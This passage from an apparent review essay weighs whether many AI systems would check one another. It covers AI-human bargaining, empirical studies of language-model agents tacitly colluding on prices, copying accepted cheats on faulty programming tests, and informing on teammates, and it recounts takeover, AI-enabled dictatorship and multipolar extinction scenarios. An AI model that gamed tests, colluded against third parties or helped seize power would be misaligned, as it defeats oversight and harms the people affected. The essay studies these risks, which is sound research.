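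Bargains can also fail when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war but expect them to change. Suppose the AIs would win half the time today and 90% of the time in five years. By then they would expect 80 from a war, so people could hope for at most 20 in any settlement. On these numbers, people would do better to fight now, when they can expect 40. The AIs could promise not to exploit their future strength, but they couldn't make the promise believable. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities. By the same reasoning, a sudden takeoff would make trade a much less reliable substitute for alignment than a gradual one would.

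Goldstein adds that enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave few such boundaries to agree on, so one of his proposals is to give them territory. He also restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to much stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. So law and trade might protect people while humans and AIs are roughly equal in power, but it is much less clear that they would do so afterwards.

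### Narrow systems and strong defences

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein all discuss AIs with goals of their own. The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that people need to build such AIs to get the benefits of superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he imagines a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, might draw on immense knowledge of history and chemistry but only translate text. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any one system redesigning itself.

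Drexler calls the case for treating such a collection as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents. A user can consult one system and then ask its competitor to criticise the answer, which would be impossible if the two were really one. And a system that always applies the same fixed function cannot negotiate with another or adapt to its plans. (Cooperation by code inspection doesn't require negotiation, but it does require each system to see the other's code, which their builders might be able to prevent.)

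Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* directly contradicts the prerequisite claim, calling the alignment of superintelligent entities "neither necessary nor sufficient". The essay argues that it isn't necessary because people can divide up large undertakings, as organizations already do. Competing AIs would propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from other AIs, and specialized systems would carry them out and monitor progress. It isn't sufficient because careless or malicious people could still deploy something dangerous. The essay still describes progress in alignment as extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful, but rejects the claim that safety has to wait for a breakthrough.

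Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects that either the separate services will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and so be unable to do what people need, or one of them will have enough of it to bring back the entire alignment problem. He also expects that somebody else's undivided system would improve rapidly and end the world before people with narrow services could save it.

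Drexler answered that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument that people can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. That argument doesn't assume that any system's intelligence is limited. This seems right, but it doesn't address an undivided system that someone else controls. Salib and Goldstein argue that every leading AI company is pursuing the abilities that make a misaligned system dangerous, including strategic reasoning and the capacity to get things done in the world. So people will probably have to live with general-purpose agents even if nobody needs them.

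For that case, Drexler proposes building defences first. AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. People would then deploy the winning defences with a generous margin of safety, and monitor the physical resources of anyone who might be dangerous. He thinks that, with enough preparation, the world could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share human values. He points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. He admits that he leaves out the politics, including how powerful states would come to accept such an arrangement. His plan also requires defenders to have useful superintelligent services before anyone has a dangerous agent, which a gradual takeoff makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

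The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more everyday version of this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters. Against accidents, they recommend methods used in other kinds of engineering, such as monitoring a system and giving it no more access than its task requires. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

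The email example is convincing about people who misuse an obedient system, but less so about a misaligned AI that already works inside a company, because the company has given that AI its passwords. Restricting access would still help, but it would also limit the work the AI can do. For example, an AI needs access to the accounts to do the accounting. A company that expects its rivals to grant wider access will find such restrictions expensive.

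## Would misaligned systems act together? The evidence

Most arguments about alliances between AIs rest on thought experiments and history. In the last few years, researchers have also put several language models (systems like the one behind ChatGPT) into the same market, team or test and recorded what happened. Their results bear on three ways ten AIs might fail to check one another. Similar training could give the AIs the same flaws, so that they go wrong together without ever interacting. They could cooperate tacitly, with each going easy on the others because doing so benefits it. Or they could form a deliberate alliance against people. There is a lot of evidence for shared flaws and some for tacit cooperation, but very little either way about deliberate alliances.

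### Do models make the same mistakes?

An AI that checks another's work is more useful if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even when these came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve.

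Suppose a checker approves an answer whenever it would have given the same one, and it is wrong on 20% of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If both models chose among three wrong answers at random, the checker would approve about 7% of the first model's mistakes. If they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would approve 12%. If they also tended to fail on the same questions, so that the checker was wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong, it would approve 30%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of leniency when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company.

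Random choice is a harsh baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models in their sample to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They studied 38 models, which make 703 pairs, on ten sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the greatest possible overlap, the pairs with the most similar patterns in their writing scored 0.167, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the excess overlap, but it wouldn't remove it. (Part of what remains may simply reflect questions that are hard for every model.)

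Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". Some overlap is unavoidable, since everyone gets surprising events wrong. The models Spiro used are also now old.

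These studies support the premise that AIs share flaws from training, but the flaws are in knowledge and judgement. Two models can hold the same false belief while pursuing different goals. Shared errors make it more plausible that ten AIs would all be aligned or all be misaligned, but a multiple-choice test can't show how likely that is.

### Do models collude without being told to?

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set up a market in which two separate GPT-4 agents each set one seller's price for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not message each other. Over 42 runs with two versions of the instructions, prices consistently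 settled above the competitive level. Under the version that emphasized profit more, the two sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have.

Some agents warned in their notes against starting a price war. To test whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. This resembles the sabotage game played over many rounds, in which fear of retaliation can keep both AIs quiet. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. With production costs of 1 per unit, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

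Agents can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several goods divided the market among themselves.

But this cooperation can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, and varied the agents' instructions, information and number.

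| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-run profit ("patient") | 22% |
| One patient agent, one told to value immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
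| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or information weakened the cooperation, but a difference in size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The result for five sellers is especially relevant to alliances, because those agents could not keep prices up even though they had the same goal and were the same kind of AI.

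The way a company sets up its agent also makes a difference. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a tougher market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds drifted towards competition when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. (Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.)

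The pricing studies support the premise of tacit cooperation by showing that two AIs with opposed interests can settle into an arrangement that hurts a third party, without any message or agreement. In a world of rival AIs, people could be that third party. But each agent in the studies was earning profits for its seller, as instructed. None joined a competitor against its own seller, which an alliance of misaligned systems would require.

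### Does misconduct spread?

Checks and balances could also fail if AIs learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that exploit flaws in how people or software score their work. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test and allowed agents to stop and report the problem instead. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. About 16,000 of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

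When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. So even when a reviewer catches almost every cheat, the record can still show other agents how to cheat.

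Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if the honest ones posted warnings. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if the record showed that it had.

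The habit of cheating did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

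This looks more like workers copying a shortcut than a conspiracy, since the agents had no common plan and did not need each other's help to cheat. It supports the premise of shared flaws, and it also shows that a weakness developers rarely see when they test one agent can appear in almost the whole team once one agent's cheat succeeds.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller average effect on similar tasks. They put 1,260 agents into 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model, plus a scripted fourth teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when the teammate admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% when it said it had reported the broken test.

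The averages are misleading because several of the seven models had almost no room to change. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the teammate's message. DeepSeek V4 Pro did respond, with 78% of its agents cheating when the teammate was silent, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message. Vaid's main model rarely cheated alone, so its cheating rate had plenty of room to rise. An honest example can evidently spread too, at least among models whose behavior isn't already fixed.

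The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that one AI will inform on another. The two Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 20% or fewer. Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the team's messages made little difference. Vaid found similar results for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

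These results are evidence against the idea that AIs naturally cover for each other. But the reliable informers were the models that followed the rule themselves, which is much more encouraging for people who expect some AIs to be aligned than for people who hope misaligned AIs will report one another. Nobody offered a reward for informing, though, so a cheating model might still report a rival if it gained from doing so. Good behaviour is also not a fixed trait of one company's models. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

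Something similar seems to have happened outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which misconduct apparently spread through a message board. The foundation has no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much of the misconduct spread from one agent to another. For the same reason, agents that might have objected may never have seen the messages.

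### Agents that fail to cooperate

An alliance requires AIs to cooperate well, and they sometimes fail to do so even when people ask them to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told them all to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and shared. The weaker o3-mini managed 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, managed 79%.

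To locate the fault, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's score. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%. So o3 could do the work, but it withheld information from copies of itself for no gain. This is some evidence against the theory that copies will act as one. The withholding may be easy to overcome, though, since a small bonus for sharing greatly improved the performance of models that had withheld information. The eight models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

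Studies of social dilemmas, in which each player gains by letting the others down, have had similar results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in games where players contribute to a common pot, while more traditional models did better. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one model cooperated in 99% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when it could remember one past round, but in only 25% when it could remember eighty. Three other models cooperated almost all the time, however many rounds they could remember.

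*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites another experiment, in which stronger reasoners betrayed their partners more readily in single-round games. The theory predicts this for players that cannot read each other's code. The more important question is whether letting them read it would restore cooperation.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read their opponents' code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in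 the code with meaningless strings.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them after reading the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. This gives the code-inspection argument some support, but only for short programs that play a simple game. The AIs in these experiments did not read each other directly.

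### What nobody has tested

Researchers have also reported some models protecting other models from people, which comes closer to a deliberate alliance than fixing prices or copying a cheat. But no experiment has yet brought together AIs with opposed long-term goals of their own and enough real power to gain from turning on people. The pricing agents pursued profit because they were instructed to, and the programming agents had little at stake beyond a test score. Karnofsky was concerned about AIs that behave well until they have a good chance of winning, which a simulated market doesn't give them.

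Experience from ordinary use can't yet supply the missing evidence. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain how interactions between agents will look at scale, and warns that these could outnumber interactions involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

Researchers could test more directly whether misaligned AIs would act together, without giving them real power. For example, they could train several models to pursue different hidden goals, let them negotiate in private, and reward any model that exposes a plot. If the models regularly exposed each other, that would be the first direct evidence for the hope that AIs could keep each other in check. If they regularly kept quiet, the argument that AIs would form an alliance would depend less on mathematical proofs and the historical analogy to the conquistadors. Either result would be most informative about AIs of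 roughly today's ability, which people would have to rely on first.

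## The case that aligned systems could solve the remaining problems

Suppose the ten companies succeed, and each has an AI that tries to do what the company wants. The companies still compete, their governments still distrust each other, and no law or treaty yet covers what the AIs may do to one another. Some defenders of single-system alignment would have the AIs solve these problems, since they could bargain, draft treaties and propose laws better than people. If that worked, alignment would be nearly sufficient as well as necessary.

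Researchers argued about this at length in 2021, in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch had described ways competition could drive humanity extinct with no single person or machine to blame, such as through a "Production Web" of automated companies. Several commenters replied that AIs that really served their owners would foresee such an outcome and help prevent it.

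### Letting AI design the cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, understood Critch to be arguing that keeping an AI aligned makes it perform somewhat worse, so competition pushes every company to accept a little less alignment. On her reading, AIs that are good at making deals could agree to stop this, so researchers should learn how to build them. Kosoy thought the argument had merit, but objected that a company with an aligned AI that is bad at cooperating can ask that AI to design a better one.

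She added that uncooperative AIs would have a reason to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others were doing the same. For example, suppose two companies' AIs must each decide whether to respect a safety limit. If both respect it, each company gets 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. An AI could rewrite itself to respect the limit only when dealing with an AI that has verifiably made the same change. If 5% of the others have done so, its average payoff rises from 1 to 1.1, and it still gets 1 when dealing with the rest. But if rewriting lowers its payoff by 0.2, it comes out ahead only once more than 10% of the others have changed. So the first AIs to change need rewriting to lower their payoff very little and the checks to be reliable. Kosoy considered it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but said the question needed more research.

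A commenter on Critch's 2020 survey of research areas made the more modest claim that single-system alignment may be a prerequisite for some of the tools Critch wants. Once developers can build an AI that does what one person wants, they can build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. The commenter warned that slipshod alignment might not be good enough for this. That seems right, since an AI with goals of its own could add terms that serve those goals to an agreement that neither side fully understands. Christiano likewise suggested that aligned AIs could help people negotiate, and could represent their interests in a society too complicated for them to follow.

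A broker has more than one principal, however, so someone must decide how it should weigh each side's wishes and how to stop either side from gaining by exaggerating. Kosoy acknowledged that serving several users requires extra technical research. Each side could instead send its own AI to negotiate, which requires only single-system alignment, but the AIs would still have to bargain with each other.

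Kosoy also noted that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AIs to be bad at coordinating. The skills that would let aligned AIs keep a treaty, such as reading each other's code, could also let misaligned ones form an alliance against people. So the better someone expects AIs to be at cooperating, the more reason they have to fear many misaligned systems and to be hopeful about many aligned ones.

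### Advisers who warn of ruin

Carl Shulman, who has long studied risks from advanced AI, made the most concrete case for relying on aligned advisers. He began by arguing that few governments would have to agree. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than the risk of human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

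If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't lie to it about an approaching catastrophe, superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of each major power the likely consequences of war, or of letting some country become a haven for unregulated AI, including the leaders' own deaths. The advisers would also help each government detect and stop any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it. The major powers could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to stay ahead of everyone else even if aligning their AI were a large handicap.

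Shulman compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war rather than to concern about the climate. A leader doesn't need to be altruistic to avoid a war that would kill him, whereas a government that cuts its carbon emissions pays now for benefits that mostly go to other people, many of them not yet born.

Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening control over their technology until humans died out this century. He put the chance of one power or system taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Shulman thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned AIs too much freedom. He argued that aligning each AI reasonably well would seem to remove "a supermajority of the risk", even if the AIs that might rebel came from several companies or countries.

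This is a strong argument against stories in which everyone drifts into an obvious disaster that nobody wants. It is weaker when the danger is uncertain or when one side expects to benefit from it. Shulman himself said that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the major powers before those powers could stop them.

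### Advisers who are loyal but mistaken

Another participant in the thread described how loyal AI advisers could lead their governments into war. Two governments leave most military decisions to AIs, wrongly believing that the AIs are very good at making them. The AIs sincerely try to serve their governments. They recommend threats that will be carried out automatically if the other side crosses some line, explain them, and honestly persuade their leaders that this is the safest strategy. When something triggers the threats, the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders keep the AIs in command because they still consider them the best commanders available. The war ends in extinction or permanent collapse.

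Shulman doubted that governments would completely and irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent. If AIs were capable enough for governments to let them launch nuclear weapons, he thought they wouldn't be awful at forecasting the risk. Bargaining might still fail, but the AI advisers should have told governments beforehand how likely that was.

The other participant replied that leaders might see an AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume it was just as good at this one. Competition could make them eager to deploy it before testing it thoroughly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their AIs correctly, that might be because researchers had already worked on cooperation between AIs and built realistic simulations to test it. In that case, the delegation argument would depend on some of the research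 it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Shulman's reply is convincing for an AI that is equally good at everything. But an AI can learn to write software from millions of programs that work or fail, while it has no past wars between AI-run armies to learn from. Its forecasts could therefore be excellent in general but poor about such wars, the subject that matters most here.

Even perfect forecasts might not be enough. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a total nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to agree.

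One reason is that several agreements may be reasonable, with no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose two AIs are dividing territory between their countries. One division gives the first AI's country land worth 10 and the second's land worth 3, while another gives each country land worth 5. The first AI was trained to prefer the largest total, and the second to prefer equal shares. Each has committed itself to rejecting anything it considers unfair, because a negotiator who accepts any offer is easy to exploit. They fail to agree and both countries get nothing, although either division would have left both better off. The AIs could first negotiate over which rule of fairness to use, but each rule favours one side, so they would face the same problem.

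The other reason is that one AI may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff, a version of the disagreement that Goldstein thinks can cause wars. Both may have reasoned well, because the evidence may fit both views. Torges suggests that such differences could come from chance events in training, including the random numbers used to start it.

Research on people gives some support to the worry about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Torges cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. But people with different ideas of fairness still often reach agreements, and AIs might too. Torges allows that advanced AIs might reason their way to a rule both could accept, but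 sees no guarantee that training would favour such reasoning. Companies tend to copy each other's methods, which could help, since AIs with similar training may have similar ideas of fairness.

Binding promises could help or hurt. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* that AIs might deploy agents bound by instructions that others can inspect. These agents could promise to cooperate with anyone who had made the same promise, as in Kosoy's argument. They could also bind both sides to incompatible demands before either could compromise.

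For these reasons, Torges thinks developers should start on the problem themselves instead of leaving it to their AIs. People today can see that a war would be terrible, but they don't know which rule of fairness would favour them in a future negotiation, so they should find it easier to agree on one. A highly capable AI could predict much better what its side would gain from each rule, and so might hold out for more. Developers could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together.

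### Aligned with whom?

Even excellent advisers may serve only a few people. In a comment on Critch's 2020 survey, Kosoy distinguished aligning one AI with one user from aligning all AIs together with society. She described three outcomes, depending on which kinds of alignment keep up with AI's growing abilities.

| Outcome | What keeps up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Neither kind of alignment | AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing people value |
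| **B** | Alignment with individual users only | A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or rival factions go to war |
| **C** | Alignment with users and with society | The future is good for everyone |

Kosoy thought outcome C was arguably better than B, and B better than A, but she could imagine versions of B worse than A. A permanent and cruel dictatorship might be one. Aligning single systems avoids A, but it doesn't determine whether people get B or C.

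She thought much would depend on what it costs to build a powerful AI. If it takes an enormous investment, whoever controls the AI has all the power, so either its design must be democratic or access to it must be closely guarded. If useful AI is cheap enough for everyone to own, she still expected a free market to lead to B, because companies and governments could buy far more of it than everyone else, who would eventually become irrelevant. Her remedy was regulation to spread AI's power more evenly, which she compared to the state's monopoly on violence. If the cost falls in between, there might be many powerful AIs but far fewer than there are people, and they would need to be good at cooperating with each other.

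Christiano took Critch to be more concerned about failures in which nobody gets what they want. But outcome B is a serious problem for the delegation argument, because it can happen even when the AI works as intended. If a chief executive wants to take over a country, an AI aligned with him will try to help, unless its developers have trained it to refuse. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the team's guesses, ranging from 2% to 20%, at how likely a chief executive is to become dictator with AI's help, provided that AIs don't take over themselves. The team thinks a takeover by a small group would add to the risk. The tenfold range shows how little anyone knows about this, but even 2% is a lot for a danger that better single-system alignment could make worse.

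Giving everyone an aligned AI would help, though perhaps not enough. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who has written about people gradually losing influence to AI, grants that AIs aligned with one person or organization will at some point start working on that problem for them. But a citizen with one modest AI would still lose most arguments to a ministry running ten thousand better ones, even if all the AIs were perfectly aligned.

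### Aligned AI in many hands

If power does spread, the danger may change from dictatorship to war. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, describes how this could happen as order-following AIs spread. Herd expects the first human-level AIs to follow orders because that looks easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge like having power. To stop others from building such AIs, those people would have to sabotage rival projects through software and then monitor the world for new ones. These efforts might fail or provoke a nuclear war.

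Herd thinks that once many people control self-improving AIs, one of those people will eventually order an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI could build self-copying factories underground, or even away from Earth, until it had a weapon that would work. He thinks surprise would favour the attacker because explosions are easier to cause than to prevent.

An honest adviser doesn't necessarily make this safer. Suppose a government's AI estimates a 30% chance that a rival will strike first this year and win, and an 80% chance that its own surprise attack would succeed. Waiting gives the government a 70% chance of being safe, and attacking gives it 80%. An adviser that cares only about its own government's safety would recommend an attack. The rival's adviser might make the same calculation, and once each side suspects this, waiting looks even worse. But if a treaty with inspections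 cut the chance of a rival's attack to 10%, both advisers would recommend keeping the treaty. So the advisers' honesty helps only if they can find a treaty that both sides can check.

The risk of an attack also grows with the number of people in control. If each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others, the chance of an attack each year is about 5% with five people and about 87% with two hundred. Over ten years, the chance with five people is about 39%. This fits Herd's later view that the world could survive a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that nobody has yet thought of.

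Herd concluded after discussion that the first groups with such AI would probably try to stop others from building it, even at great risk. He hopes they will instead declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AIs to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits broadly. He also hopes that talking to a superhuman AI will make the danger obvious to them. His solution is therefore quite close to Shulman's, but it has to work before the technology spreads. One reply to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that preventing others from seizing control for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling the world forever. Another suggests a coalition that would tell powerful AIs to "do the right thing" rather than serve their makers' ambitions. This would require more than alignment with a single principal, and the coalition's members would have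 to agree on what the right thing is or how an AI should decide.

Herd's scenario depends on attack being easier than defence. If aligned AIs could secure computer networks, factories and cities faster than other AIs could find ways to attack them, it would matter much less how many people had one. Herd admits that his scenario isn't inevitable.

Critch argues that, even if nobody plans an attack, "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power won't automatically make society healthier and may bring a destructive outcome sooner. For example, giving both sides in a lawsuit a brilliant lawyer may lead to a quick settlement, or to a longer and more expensive fight. He would rather design AIs from the start to fit into society, by making them transparent and easy for outsiders to recognise as fair and beneficial. Otherwise people will fight over what the AIs are doing and whom they favour.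 He concedes that a very well aligned AI might redesign itself in this way for its user's sake, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

### Competent, heeded and in time

For delegation to work, the advisers must be good at bargaining and able to recognize when they aren't. Developers can't infer this from an AI's skill at programming or science. In the information-sharing experiments, the otherwise capable o3 withheld information that its own copies needed. Later models may do better, but negotiation between rivals is harder than that task, so a more relevant test would use AIs from different companies, acting for principals with opposed interests.

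People also have to act on the advice. Scientists have clearly warned governments about climate change for decades, but governments have done much less than the warnings call for. Shulman's appeal to leaders' fear of death gives good reason to expect a better response to an imminent war, but much less reason to expect one to a slow loss of control, which a leader may not live to see. An aligned adviser also tries to do what its principal wants, and some principals want to hear that they are right. Even a leader who wants the truth may stop consulting the adviser if each consultation takes a day and rivals let their AIs decide in seconds.

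Finally, the advice has to come early enough. AI may speed up AI research more than diplomacy, because a researcher can test a new program in minutes, while a treaty needs inspectors, votes and some trust between governments. Suppose developing a dangerous new technology and negotiating limits on it would each take ten years, and aligned AIs cut the first to one year and the second to four. The limits would then come three years after the technology instead of at the same time. A sudden takeoff makes this worse, since excellent advisers might arrive only weeks before the decisions that most need them. Shulman thinks the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between people who are still developing the technology. Those people must decide how fast to go and how much to spend on alignment before they have an aligned superintelligence to advise them.

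## Competition among systems that each serve their owners

Companies still have to compete with each other even if each one's AI does what the company wants, and Critch thinks that competition alone could end human life. His main example is the Production Web, a story he tells in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

It begins with office software that analyzes a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling quarrels among staff. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate too. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in building materials, property, construction and power. Robots and software replace their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Because banks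 are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and governments lose track of what the companies are doing. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

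Critch then changes the details and gets the same outcome. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of losing the business, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries give in. In the fastest version, automated trading organizations reach that outcome within a few years of the first one's launch. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend on which agent takes each step, and robust because the process continues when somebody interferes with one of the agents.

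His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead the way, and a friend who wanders off will hurry to catch up. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the Production Web, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. (Some of these processes are good. He approves of a proposal for private regulators to compete at making AI safe.)

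Wars can be like this too, because each side's threat of automatic retaliation makes a false alarm deadly. The governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this danger structural risk, meaning harm that comes from actors' positions relative to one another rather than from one system's fault or misuse.

### Are the companies' systems aligned?

Christiano replied in the comments that the story is about misaligned systems. In his view, a company that served its shareholders would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders would get the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it did to build factories. The AIs in the story know they could do much better for their owners but don't. Christiano therefore calls them very misaligned, and he thinks the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that they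 are.

This is a good objection to the story's ending, because shareholders want breathable air. But systems that each serve their own owners can still leave all the owners worse off. Another participant pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Suppose each of a hundred companies, all with different owners, can switch to a cheaper process that pollutes. The switch earns a company's owners 10 and does 20 of damage, spread evenly across all hundred groups of owners, so each group loses 0.2. An AI that serves only its own company's owners will switch, since they gain 10 and lose 0.2. If all hundred switch, each group gains 10 and loses 20, so every group is 10 worse off than if no company had switched, even though each AI served its owners.

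An aligned AI might foresee this and propose an agreement, as the delegation argument assumes. Christiano thinks the AI would at least explain the situation to its owners, but he accepts that an aligned system won't necessarily bargain successfully.

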